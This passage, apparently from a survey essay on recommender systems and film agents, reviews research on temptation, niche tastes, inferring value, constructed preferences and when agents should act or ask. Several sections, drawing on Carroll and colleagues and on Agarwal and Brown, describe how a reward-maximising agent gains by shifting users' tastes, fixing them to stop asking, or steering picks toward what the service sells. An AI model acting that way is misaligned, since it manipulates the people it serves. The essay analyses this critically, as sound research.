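Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item they pick, and give each item two separate quantities for each user. Enrichment, *u*, is the value she gets from consuming it. Temptation, *v* in their notation, is its immediate pull. She chooses the option with the highest choice score:

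choice score = *λ_C* *u* + (1 − *λ_C*) *v*

Her rating depends on the same two quantities with a different weight, *λ_F*. Anwar and colleagues assume that *λ_F* is greater than *λ_C*, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose *λ_C* is 0.25 and *λ_F* is 0.75. A drama has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a thriller has an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 9. The choice scores are 3.5 for the drama and 7.75 for the thriller, so the user watches the thriller. The rating scores are 6.5 for the drama and 5.25 for the thriller, so the user would rate the drama higher.

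Whether the agent should recommend the drama depends on what else she could do. Suppose the alternative is scrolling on her phone, with an enrichment of 1, a temptation of 7 and so a choice score of 5.5. She would turn down the drama and scroll, so the agent should recommend the thriller, which has an enrichment of 4. Now suppose the alternative is an early night, with an enrichment of 6, a temptation of 3 and so a choice score of 3.75. She would stay up for the thriller, even though bed is more enriching, but she would narrowly prefer bed to the drama. The agent should therefore recommend something she will decline, such as the drama, or nothing. Offering both films would be worse, because she would pick the thriller.

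The general rule is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what happens if she declines:

P(she picks *i*) × *u*(*i*) + P(she declines) × average enrichment of her alternatives

Anwar and colleagues prove that applying this rule again each round is optimal if the platform knows every quantity except which alternative is available that day.

In practice the agent has to estimate both quantities, which it can do because ratings and choices differ. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, enrichment equals 1.5 times the rating score minus 0.5 times the choice score. For the drama, this is 1.5 × 6.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 8. If people gave both quantities the same weight in ratings as in choices, the two scores would be identical and the agent could not separate the quantities.

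The agent sees which option the user chose but not the choice scores, so Anwar and colleagues estimate all the parameters together. Their method extends matrix factorisation by giving each user and item one list of numbers for enrichment and another for temptation. The system adjusts these lists and the two weights to reduce a combined error. One part of this error is the usual squared error on ratings, and the other grows whenever an option the user rejected has a higher predicted choice score than the one she took. The platform also needs to know how enriching her alternatives are on average, which Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring with short surveys.

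The simulation had 1,000 users and 250 items and ran for 75 rounds, the first 25 of which used random recommendations to gather data. The proposed method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate its inputs. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings because it kept users away from those alternatives.

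A further test used film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset that doesn't record what the site had recommended. Anwar and colleagues therefore simulated clicks from the times of the ratings. They also assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, and then treated the fitted quantities as the truth in a new simulation. The test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it provides little evidence that they hold for real viewers.

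### Popular films and niche films

Both models so far depend on people choosing things they don't really want. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a gap even when the user always picks the option she values most, because each pick counts once, however much she values it.

In each round, the service shows two films, and the viewer picks one or neither. In the main example, popular films have a base value of 1 for everyone, and picking neither has a base value of 0. Niche films suit only a small share of viewers. If that share is one in a hundred, niche films have a value of 99 for those viewers and −1 for everyone else, so that the average is zero. A random term added to every option makes the viewer's choices vary from day to day.

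If the service shows two popular films in every round, viewers pick one of them 84% of the time. Besbes and colleagues prove that this policy maximises engagement when niche fans are rare enough. Their alternative, PEAR (Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations), starts by showing one popular film and one niche film. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the viewer is a niche fan. If that probability falls below its starting value, PEAR switches to two popular films.

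They compare the policies in the limit where niche fans become vanishingly rare. The discount factor, written as γ in the reinforcement learning formula above, sets how much later rounds count:

| Discount factor | Change in engagement under PEAR | Change in utility under PEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

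The experiment loses little engagement because a viewer who dislikes niche films sees the mixed list for only about 1.1 rounds on average. The gain in utility is large because the value a niche fan gets can rise from about 2 per round to 99, even though the share of rounds in which she picks a film can rise only from 84% to nearly 100%.

Nearly all of the average gain therefore goes to a tiny group. If one viewer in a hundred is a fan, the other 99 get a slightly worse list at the start and the same list as before from then on. Calling this a 50% improvement requires adding utilities across people and accepting that one person's evening can be worth dozens of other people's. The model also makes rarer tastes more intense, only to keep the average at zero. This assumption makes learning unusually easy, because a person who values a niche film at 99 almost never passes one up, and a single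 refusal is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that the viewer is not a fan. A mild preference for niche films would take many more rounds to detect.

The conflict with engagement is also narrower than it appears from the table. In the model, with a discount factor of 0.99, the mixed list leads each ordinary viewer to make about 0.1 fewer picks in total and each niche fan to make about 15.5 more. PEAR therefore also produces more engagement overall, unless niche fans are rarer than about one in 160 viewers. With a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold is about one in 1,600. So a service that valued future engagement highly would have reason to explore all but the rarest tastes, even if engagement were its only goal.

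Besbes and colleagues also tested a simpler policy that does not require knowing the values in advance. It shows mixed lists for a fixed number of rounds and then shows only the type the viewer picked more often. In simulations, it again raised utility substantially with very little loss of engagement when few users liked niche films and the service gave heavy weight to future engagement. The researchers leave boredom, several kinds of niche film and inconsistent preferences to later work.

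### Inferring value from an anchor

PEAR improves utility without measuring it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, try to infer it from behaviour. They treat value as a hidden variable *V*, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise, and aim to calculate P(*V* = 1 | behaviours), the probability that she values the item given everything she did with it. A recommender can then optimise this probability instead of a weighted sum.

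The calculation needs an anchor, which is Milli and colleagues' term for an action whose meaning the designers think they know. They applied the method to Twitter notifications and used clicks on "See less often" as the anchor, assuming that users never click it on a notification they value. The following steps use invented counts for 100,000 notifications that an algorithm chose.

1. **Map the dependencies.** The designers draw a diagram, called a Bayesian network, of which actions affect which others. Here, value affects every action, and opening a notification makes a user more likely to press "See less often", because she then knows what it contains.
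2. **Split the opened notifications.** The designers compare these notifications with others that the service sent at random. Milli and colleagues assume that users value none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people open 10% of the random ones, they open 10% of the notifications they don't value. If they open 20% of the chosen ones, they must open 30% of those they value, since the average of 10 and 30 is 20. So of the 20,000 opened notifications, users valued 15,000 and did not value 5,000.
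3. **Calibrate the anchor.** Users pressed "See less often" on 500 of the opened notifications. By assumption, all 500 presses fell on the 5,000 that they did not value, a rate of 10%.
4. **Apply the rate to other actions.** Users replied to 2,000 of the opened notifications and pressed "See less often" on 20 of those. At a rate of 10%, 20 presses imply 200 notifications that they did not value, so they valued 90% of the ones they replied to. They watched a video in 4,000 and pressed the button on 120, which implies 1,200 that they did not value, so the figure for videos is 70%.

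The full method does this for combinations of actions. Fitted to three days of Twitter data, it raised the probability of value from a starting point of 0.5 to 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video, 0.84 after following a link and 0.93 after a reply.

These results depend heavily on the diagram. When Milli and colleagues left out the effect of clicking or opening on "See less often", the figures fell to 0.32 for a click and 0.25 for a video, as if watching were a sign of dislike. They recognised the error because the results were implausible, and the corrected diagram gave an order they found reasonable. This check is sensible, but it let the designers' expectations partly shape the measure that was meant to constrain them.

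The assumption about the anchor can fail in several ways, some more serious than others. A user may press "See less often" on a good film tip because she has had enough notifications that day. If one press in ten falls on something she values, regardless of what else she did, the figure for replies in the worked example rises from 90% to 92% and the figure for videos falls from 70% to 69%. The assumption about random notifications matters more. If users value 20% of them instead of none, replies rise to 97% and videos to 90%, which keeps the two actions in the same order but narrows the gap between them.

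The most serious failure occurs when the people who don't value something are also unlikely to say so. Suppose 4,000 users watch an autoplaying video to the end and 40 of them press the button. If users press it on 10% of the items they don't value, which is the general rate, the 40 presses imply that 400 users didn't value the video, so the method estimates the value of this behaviour at 90%. But if absorbed viewers press the button on only 2% of the videos they don't value, the 40 presses represent 2,000 users, and the correct figure is 50%. The method requires a press to depend only on value, apart from the known effects of clicking and opening. The impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model violates this requirement because it moves to the next item without judging the last one.

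Milli and colleagues suggest comparing the inferred values with users' survey answers, but their evaluation only examined whether the method ranked the actions in a plausible order. They considered using Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor for positive value and noted that people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Besbes and colleagues add that the method estimates whether a user values an item but not how much, so it would treat the niche fan's favourite and a passable popular film alike.

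For films A and B, the method would remove the need for *w*. Minutes watched would matter only as evidence of value, and 40 minutes would be weak evidence if many viewers then asked to see less of the film. The designers would still have to decide which action reveals value, and that choice would affect the ranking much as *w* did.

### Whether long-run retention is enough

Defenders of behavioural measures can reply that these models are unnecessary because people who regret the time they spend on a service eventually leave it. On this view, a service that maximises long-run retention, the share of users who keep coming back, already has to satisfy them. YouTube provides some evidence for this. In 2012 it switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, YouTube reported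 that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long term.

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) separates utility from engagement by modelling when events happen. Anwar and colleagues describe their signal of long-term satisfaction as the probability that a user returns. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models the rate at which a user consumes items. The rate grows when the utility of recommendations exceeds a natural rate of decay and shrinks when it does not, so a user who keeps getting poor recommendations eventually leaves. The user's interest also declines with prolonged use, so a service that wants engagement to last has a self-interested reason to suggest breaks.

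The two-selves model only partly supports the reply. The reflective self decides whether to start a session, so a viewer does quit when the sessions become bad for her on balance. But until then she keeps returning, whether a session is worth 4 to her or almost nothing, so her return shows only that the utility is above zero.

Retention across many members is more informative, because they have different alternatives and give up at different points. Suppose that, for the series in the table above, *W* varies evenly across members from 0.5 to 1.5. At *p* = 0.8, those who watch average eight episodes, but half the members have left, so total viewing is four episodes per member. Total viewing peaks at a *p* of about 0.57, where everyone still watches and sessions average 5.3 episodes. Maximising total viewing is much better for members than maximising session length among those who remain, but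 average utility at the peak is still only 2.7, a third less than the 4 that members would get with no moreishness.

The engagement measure in Besbes and colleagues' model covers the long run but still misses the rarest tastes, because it counts picks without regard to their value. A count of returning members would have the same weakness. *ResAct* (2022), which trains a recommender on long-term engagement, warns that rewarding longer sessions or quicker returns also makes the system favour highly active users, because they produce larger rewards. It therefore adjusts the rewards using each user's own average session length and return time.

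The disagreement is about what makes a person open the service. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self makes that decision, although they note that videos shared through other apps can start a session without it. If opening the service is instead treated like any other choice in Anwar and colleagues' model, temptation also drives it, and a high return rate may show only that the service is hard to resist. Their example is a student who watches videos when she should be preparing for an exam. By their measure, the best policy may be to let her leave, which would count as a failure if the goal were to maximise retention.

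## Whether users have settled preferences to be learned

In the models of temptation, moreishness and niche taste, a film already has some value for the viewer before the agent tries to measure it. This is true for some subjective goals but not others, and the effect of extra feedback depends on whether it is true.

Sometimes the goal depends on a private fact about the viewer, such as that she can't stand subtitles or that she already saw the film at a friend's house. Feedback works well here because random errors average out. If her true rating for a type of film is 7 and each rating she gives is typically off by 2 points, the average of 16 ratings is typically off by 0.5, and the average of 100 by 0.2.

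Sometimes a user's judgement varies with the moment. Suppose she rates slow dramas 8 at weekends and 4 on weeknights, and the agent collects equal numbers of both ratings. The average is 6, and a thousand more ratings would only make the agent more confident in an estimate that is two points off every evening. Recording the day of the week would fix this example, but logs omit many causes of variation. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence that hunger, arousal and scarcity change what people find desirable. More ratings also can't settle which judgement should count when she enjoys a thriller at ten and regrets it at midnight.

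Sometimes a viewer has no preference until the agent asks her or shows her something. Suppose she has never seen a Korean thriller or a Danish drama. Each type starts with a score of 1, and she picks between them in proportion to their scores. Each pick adds 1 to the score of the type she picked, because familiarity makes it more appealing. Statisticians call this process a Pólya urn. The share of her picks that are Korean thrillers eventually settles down, but at the start every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Two identical viewers can end up at 20% and 80% because of a few early picks. The agent's estimate becomes very precise for both of them, although neither had such a preference before making the choices that supplied the feedback and created it.

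### Trusting choices or considered judgements

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises this approach but describes its appeal. If a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, theorems guarantee that a utility function represents them, so an observer can work out from her choices what she prefers and how strongly. Much of modern economics rests on this idea. Relying on her choices also keeps others from substituting their judgment for hers. If a viewer praises documentaries but spends her evenings watching heist comedies, economists would infer that she prefers the comedies, because she gave up her time for them and gave up nothing to praise documentaries.

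The approach allows for mistakes. In a common version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to e^(β × U(*c*)), where *U* is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the viewer picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, she may prefer thrillers by one point of utility with β at 1, or by two points with β at 0.5. The data fit equally well if she prefers comedies by one point with β at −1, meaning she tends to pick what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out such readings. Few people would take the reading with negative β seriously for films, but their reason for rejecting it comes from outside the choice data.

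Stray and colleagues would rather follow people's considered judgements, which is also the approach in the two-selves model. The best argument for this is that people sometimes reverse their choices without learning anything new. Suppose an early night is worth 8 to the viewer the next day, a late thriller is worth 5 while she watches it, and she multiplies anything in the future by 0.6. On Monday, planning for Friday, she values the early night at 4.8 and the thriller at 3, so she chooses the early night. On Friday evening the early night still counts for 4.8, but the thriller is now immediate and counts for the full 5, so she watches it. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often plan to wait and then reverse as the moment approaches. Only the timing changed between Monday and Friday, so it is hard to see why Friday's choice should have more authority than Monday's plan.

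The difficulty is that reflective answers also depend on how someone asks for them.

### Preferences that people construct while choosing

The psychologist Paul Slovic's mid-1990s review, *The Construction of Preference*, opens with a story about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used earlier. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic argues that the last umpire's view best fits many human preferences.

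His main evidence comes from bets, including some that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Participants first chose between the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose each bet about equally often, but priced the 79-chip bet higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the other one higher.

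If people read their answers off a stored ranking, they should rank two options the same way whether they choose between them or put a price on each. Slovic attributes much of the difference to compatibility: asking for a price draws attention to the money at stake. When he and his colleagues replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. For a film agent, this suggests that star ratings and picks from a row of films could rank the same films differently even if neither had any random error.

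The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People watch films repeatedly, but they don't lose money for rating one film higher and watching another. Slovic also limits his claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. A viewer who has loved the same comedian for twenty years probably has a settled preference about his next film, but is less likely to have one about Danish drama.

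Recommenders can help construct users' preferences. In a controlled shopping experiment, marketing researchers found that including a product attribute in a recommendation agent gave that attribute more weight in people's purchases. The effect could persist in later choices made without the agent. A film agent that keeps asking about running time might similarly lead its user to care about running time. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* points out that shopping agents help consumers understand their own preferences and that many also steer buyers on behalf of sellers. If an agent helps to form a preference, it matters whose interests the agent serves from the first question onwards.

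The size and duration of these effects are uncertain. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that changes in people's preferences during a decision had faded a week later, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. In *No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options*, Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues tested a well-known laboratory effect on a flight-booking site. They added a decoy itinerary that was worse than one of the recommended flights, which should have made that flight look better. They found no sign that it did in more than 140,000 searches. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which choosing changes preferences mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. If so, an agent's early suggestions would influence a newcomer more than its later ones.

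### Whether satisfying preferences is the right aim

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question the literature's usual justification for recommenders, which is that they estimate what users prefer and recommend items that are good for them. This justification assumes that choices show preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that later research has contradicted. They sketch a research programme to repair the justification, so they don't rule out that recommenders could be justified.

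An agent could satisfy the two viewers at 20% and 80% equally well, and we couldn't tell from its success rate whether either had ended up with a taste that was good for her. People plainly prefer personalised recommendations to a random list, which counts in favour of recommenders but doesn't help anyone choose between two competent policies that produce different tastes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the criticism to AI alignment in general, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which have no common scale. A viewer may value one film for its honesty and another for making her mother laugh, with no fact about how much of one equals a given amount of the other. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate. For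 a film agent, these might forbid exploiting a viewer's tiredness and require a warning before a harrowing film.

Their objection is weaker for a film agent than for a general-purpose assistant. They accept that learning a reward from people can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, and picking tonight's film is often such a task. Role standards would also leave hundreds of acceptable films, and the agent would still need something like the user's preferences to choose among them. The standards matter most where preferences are least settled, for instance in deciding whether the agent may try to change the user's taste.

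### Which self's reward counts

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the recommendations themselves cause. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a way to describe it precisely. To the states, actions and rewards of standard reinforcement learning, they add a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function *R_θ*. An action can change both the outside situation *s* and the person's θ, with probability:

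T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The same evening can therefore have several values, depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The designers then have to decide which evaluations count.

Suppose the film agent can show a slow film each evening or do nothing. With the viewer's original taste, a slow film is worth −10. One such film is enough to give her an acquired taste, with which the next is worth +10, and one evening without a slow film returns her to her original taste. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and over ten evenings they give these results:

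| Objective | Taste that judges each evening | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste at the time | Shows slow films (−10 + 90 = 80) |
| Final reward | The taste she ends up with | Shows slow films (100) |
| Initial reward | The taste she starts with | Nothing |
| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without the agent | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Her taste at the time, but the agent must leave its course unchanged | Nothing |
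| Myopic | Her taste at the time, looking only one evening ahead | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the designers pick | Depends on their pick |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could have, none of which may lose out compared with having no agent | Nothing |

Many people would say that a good friend should introduce her to slow films, but five of the eight objectives rule this out. If the slow films are replaced with conspiracy videos that turn her into a conspiracy theorist, which is close to Carroll and colleagues' example, the reward numbers stay the same and so do the agent's choices. Under the real-time and final objectives, however, the agent now does something that looks like manipulation. The two cases can't be told apart from the reward numbers, which leave out the facts about the films and the viewer that separate education from corruption.

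Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles the final objective. Learning a reward model once and then training against it can resemble the initial objective.

Judging everything by a person's initial taste can keep that taste from changing. If the viewer already believes the conspiracies when the agent learns her preferences, the agent will keep showing them and will pull her back if she drifts away. Updating the reward model later may not help, because by then she may ask for more of the same. The initial objective can also push people away from their starting taste. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest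 ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would keep him writing even though it made him miserable.

Shortening the period over which the agent adds up rewards solves only part of the problem. Suppose changing the viewer's taste lowers enjoyment by 20 points in total but then adds 0.1 points every evening. The gain exceeds the loss only after 200 evenings, so an agent that plans a year ahead has a reason to attempt the change, but one that plans a month ahead does not. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for a simple class of problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the new taste allows a higher average reward than the old one, the change is always worthwhile under the real-time objective when the planning horizon is long enough. However, a short horizon encourages clickbait,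 because clickbait raises today's reward and the harm from lost trust appears only later.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which permits influence as long as it leaves no possible version of the person worse off by that version's own standards. If slow films were worth 1 under her original taste instead of −10, the agent could show them. But an objection from one version is enough to block a change, so ParetoUD may prevent people from acquiring worthwhile tastes, which often begin with a few bad evenings.

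A viewer can also have preferences about how her tastes change. She might ask the agent to get her into slower films, or tell it never to make her more anxious about crime. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such wishes directly, and they suggest extending it so that reward functions can evaluate the change itself. Kanwal and Tran similarly propose that designers govern how AI systems influence preferences and check whether people endorse the result on reflection. Endorsement is weaker evidence when it comes only after the influence, because people usually approve of changes they have already undergone. An explicit request made beforehand avoids that problem, though it still gives the person's earlier wishes special weight.

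### Steering tastes through menus

An agent needs no explicit model of persuasion to shift preferences. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a bandit problem in which the user's past picks affect her future ones. In each round, the recommender shows a menu of *k* items out of *n*, and the user picks one. The probability that she picks item *i* from menu *K* is:

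f_i(v) / Σ f_j(v)

The sum covers the items on the menu. The vector *v*, her memory, holds each item's share of her past picks, with older picks weighted less. The functions *f* turn her memory into scores, and the recommender isn't given them.

Suppose a pick loses half its weight in a user's memory each round, and a genre's score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of that memory. She has picked a thriller, another thriller and then a comedy, which now have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Comedy therefore makes up 57% of her memory and scores 0.66, while documentaries score 0.2. If she is offered a comedy and a documentary, the probability that she picks the documentary is 0.2/(0.66 + 0.2), or 23%. If she does pick it, documentaries rise to 53% of her memory, and the probability that she picks the documentary the next time she sees the same menu is 60%.

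Agarwal and Brown measure the recommender's regret, which is the gap between the reward it collected and the reward from the best fixed mix of picks in a target set. They look for algorithms that shrink the average regret per round towards zero. The target set matters because the recommender controls only the menu. For example, if the user likes everything equally and sees two items at a time, no item can get more than half of her picks in the long run.

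When memory is long and the scores change smoothly, one algorithm does as well as any mix of picks the recommender could produce regardless of the user's history. When scores rise roughly in proportion to familiarity and older picks gradually lose influence, the recommender can do as well as almost every possible mix. A service that earned money only from thrillers could then shift nearly all of a user's picks to thrillers, for example by repeatedly showing them beside genres the user has forgotten.

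For more general preferences, however, Agarwal and Brown show that computing the reward of the best self-sustaining mix is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Learning is also slow when memories are very short, unless the scores have the right structure. These theorems are about a model of choice and don't show how much recommendations change real tastes. The model also measures reward to the recommender, such as sales or advertising revenue. A low-regret algorithm may therefore serve the viewer well or badly, and her choices alone won't show which, because by the end they match what the service wanted to sell.

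### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, and others have proposed a different model, the assistance game, in which the agent and user have the same goal but only the user knows what it is. The agent assigns a probability to each possible goal and treats clicks, ratings and corrections as evidence about which one is right. It therefore gains nothing by getting a viewer to give a high rating that doesn't reflect her enjoyment.

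Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to ask. Suppose the right type of film is worth 1, the wrong type is worth −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 because it annoys the user. If the agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she wants a comedy, choosing a comedy is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent asks. Once the probability passes 0.95, choosing without asking is better. For similar reasons, the agent should usually accept a correction or let the user switch it off, because her intervention suggests that it has misread the goal.

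This approach works well for private facts, and it can also handle judgements that vary if the designers model the variation. Suppose the viewer watches one film a week and has a 10% chance each week of switching between wanting comedies and wanting dramas. A week after a clear answer, the agent's confidence has fallen to 0.9, below the threshold, so it asks again and earns 0.9 a week. An agent that assumes fixed tastes and gets no other feedback would ask only once and, after many weeks, do no better than chance. Neither agent can determine whether the viewer's preferences at ten o'clock or those at midnight should count as the user's.

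This approach has a problem when the agent can change the user's preferences. Suppose a run of comedies would permanently fix her taste on comedies. If the agent measures satisfaction by her taste at the time, it would then earn 1 a week without asking, instead of 0.9. Showing her a comedy in a week when she wanted a drama earns 1.9 less than asking, but the agent makes up the loss in 19 weeks once her taste is fixed. It therefore has an incentive to make her more predictable so that it can stop asking. Measuring satisfaction by her original taste would remove this incentive, but the agent would then ignore any genuine change in her taste.

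Learning more about the viewer's preferences doesn't resolve this. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers already know all of the person's possible reward functions and how they change, and the eight objectives still conflict. An agent unsure which of the viewer's selves should count could ask her, but one of those selves would have to answer, and she might form her view only as she replied. Asking is still useful if the agent does it before her taste changes. For example, it could propose a month of slower films and wait for her to agree.

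## The argument for testing autonomy where mistakes are cheap

A film agent that never asks its viewer before choosing will sometimes start the wrong film, but asking before every choice is annoying. One approach is to let the agent act alone when a mistake would do little harm, and see how well it does before trusting it with more important decisions. The idea goes back to 1990s work on software that sorted e-mail and managed calendars.

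### Thresholds for acting and suggesting

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described two such assistants, a mail clerk and a calendar manager. Each one recorded the situations its user faced and the action she took in each. In a new situation, the agent looked up the most similar stored ones (five, for example), predicted what she would do and calculated a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action, and she could accept it or do something else. If it was above a higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and listed the action in a report she could read later. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so she could require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse.

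The confidence formula compares the cases that support the prediction with those that don't:

confidence = (1 − (d_same / n_same) / (d_other / n_other)) × n_near / N

The agent considers *N* past situations, of which *n_near* are similar enough to count. In *n_same* of these the user took the predicted action, and in *n_other* she did something else. The two *d* terms are the distances to the closest case of each kind. Suppose the film agent considers the five most similar evenings, and all are near enough to count. The viewer chose a comedy on four of them, the closest at a distance of 0.4, and a thriller on one, at 0.8. The confidence in a comedy is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or about 0.88. If the split is instead three to two and the closest evening of each kind is at 0.5, the confidence is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.3 for suggesting a film and 0.8 for starting one, the agent would start a comedy in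 the first case and only suggest one in the second.

The agent's confidence score measures how well past cases agree. It isn't a probability, so an agent with a confidence of 0.88 won't necessarily be right 88% of the time. Maes and Kozierok proposed showing users the scores of earlier right and wrong predictions to help them set sensible thresholds. They tested seven calendar agents with simulated users on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected agents to learn more slowly from real users, who are less consistent.

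They also had a reason unrelated to accuracy for increasing autonomy gradually. People given a fully autonomous agent on the first day may feel they have lost control, while those who watch it improve can learn how it makes decisions. Maes developed the scheme further in a 1994 article. The tasks she had in mind included choosing books, films and music, according to Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of course notes on that article.

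Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, pointed out a gap in the 1994 design. In their example, a message arrives from David Fleming about a hockey pool. The user files David's messages in one folder and hockey messages in another, and the two actions score 2.272 and 2.201. With scores this close, the agent has low confidence and probably does nothing, leaving the user to notice. Fleming and Cohen therefore added a "bother" threshold. The agent calculates how useful a question would be, based partly on how close the scores are and how often it has interrupted her recently, and asks the question if the result is high enough. Less pressing questions go into a box that she can open when she likes. They suggested the same design for recommender systems, though their position paper offered worked examples and no user trial. A short question would help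 the film agent when a comedy and a thriller nearly tie.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Neither scheme does much to help the user decide where to set the thresholds. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz, derives them from how much each action would help or hurt the user. Its example is LookOut, a program that read the e-mail a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut could open the calendar, ask whether she wanted it, or do nothing. The value of each option depended on whether she wanted to schedule something, so the program used its probability estimate to calculate each option's average value and picked the highest.

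For a film agent deciding at eight o'clock whether to start a film, the values might be:

| What the agent does | She wants a film | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Starts one | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that she wants a film, asking is worth 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) on average, and the values for the other two rows are calculated the same way. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 0.25, asking is best between 0.25 and about 0.86, and starting the film is best above that.

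These thresholds change with the circumstances. If the viewer is on the phone, an unwanted film might be worth 0 instead of 0.2, which raises the upper threshold to 0.89. Horvitz describes this effect for users who are concentrating on another task. Being in a hurry has the opposite effect, because a rushed user loses more when the program fails to offer help she needs.

Horvitz also recommends that an agent do less when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, the film agent could show a row of comedies instead of starting one, which would make a wrong guess less annoying. LookOut's users could also set its two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that these thresholds still imply some view of the drawbacks and benefits, even if nobody writes it down.

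### What a mistake costs

Once the viewer has asked for a film, doing nothing is no longer a sensible option, and the problem becomes simpler. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's choice is right, *L* the cost of a wrong choice, and *c* the cost of a question whose answer settles the matter. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and asking costs *c*, so the agent should act without asking when:

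(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L

Suppose a question costs the viewer 20 pence in annoyance and a wrong film costs her £2. The agent should then act without asking whenever *p* is above 0.9. It should book a non-refundable £500 trip to a film festival without asking only if *p* is above 0.9996. When a mistake costs less than 20 pence, as with a song she can skip, it should never ask. The agent in the assistance game that stopped asking at a probability of 0.95 followed the same rule, with *L* at 2 and *c* at 0.1.

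Overconfidence is much more expensive when *L* is large. A film agent that estimates *p* at 0.95 when the truth is 0.8 loses 40 pence an evening on average, twice the cost of asking. A booking agent that estimates *p* at 0.9997 when the truth is 0.99 loses an average of £5 per booking, 25 times the cost of asking, even though its estimate is off by less than one percentage point.

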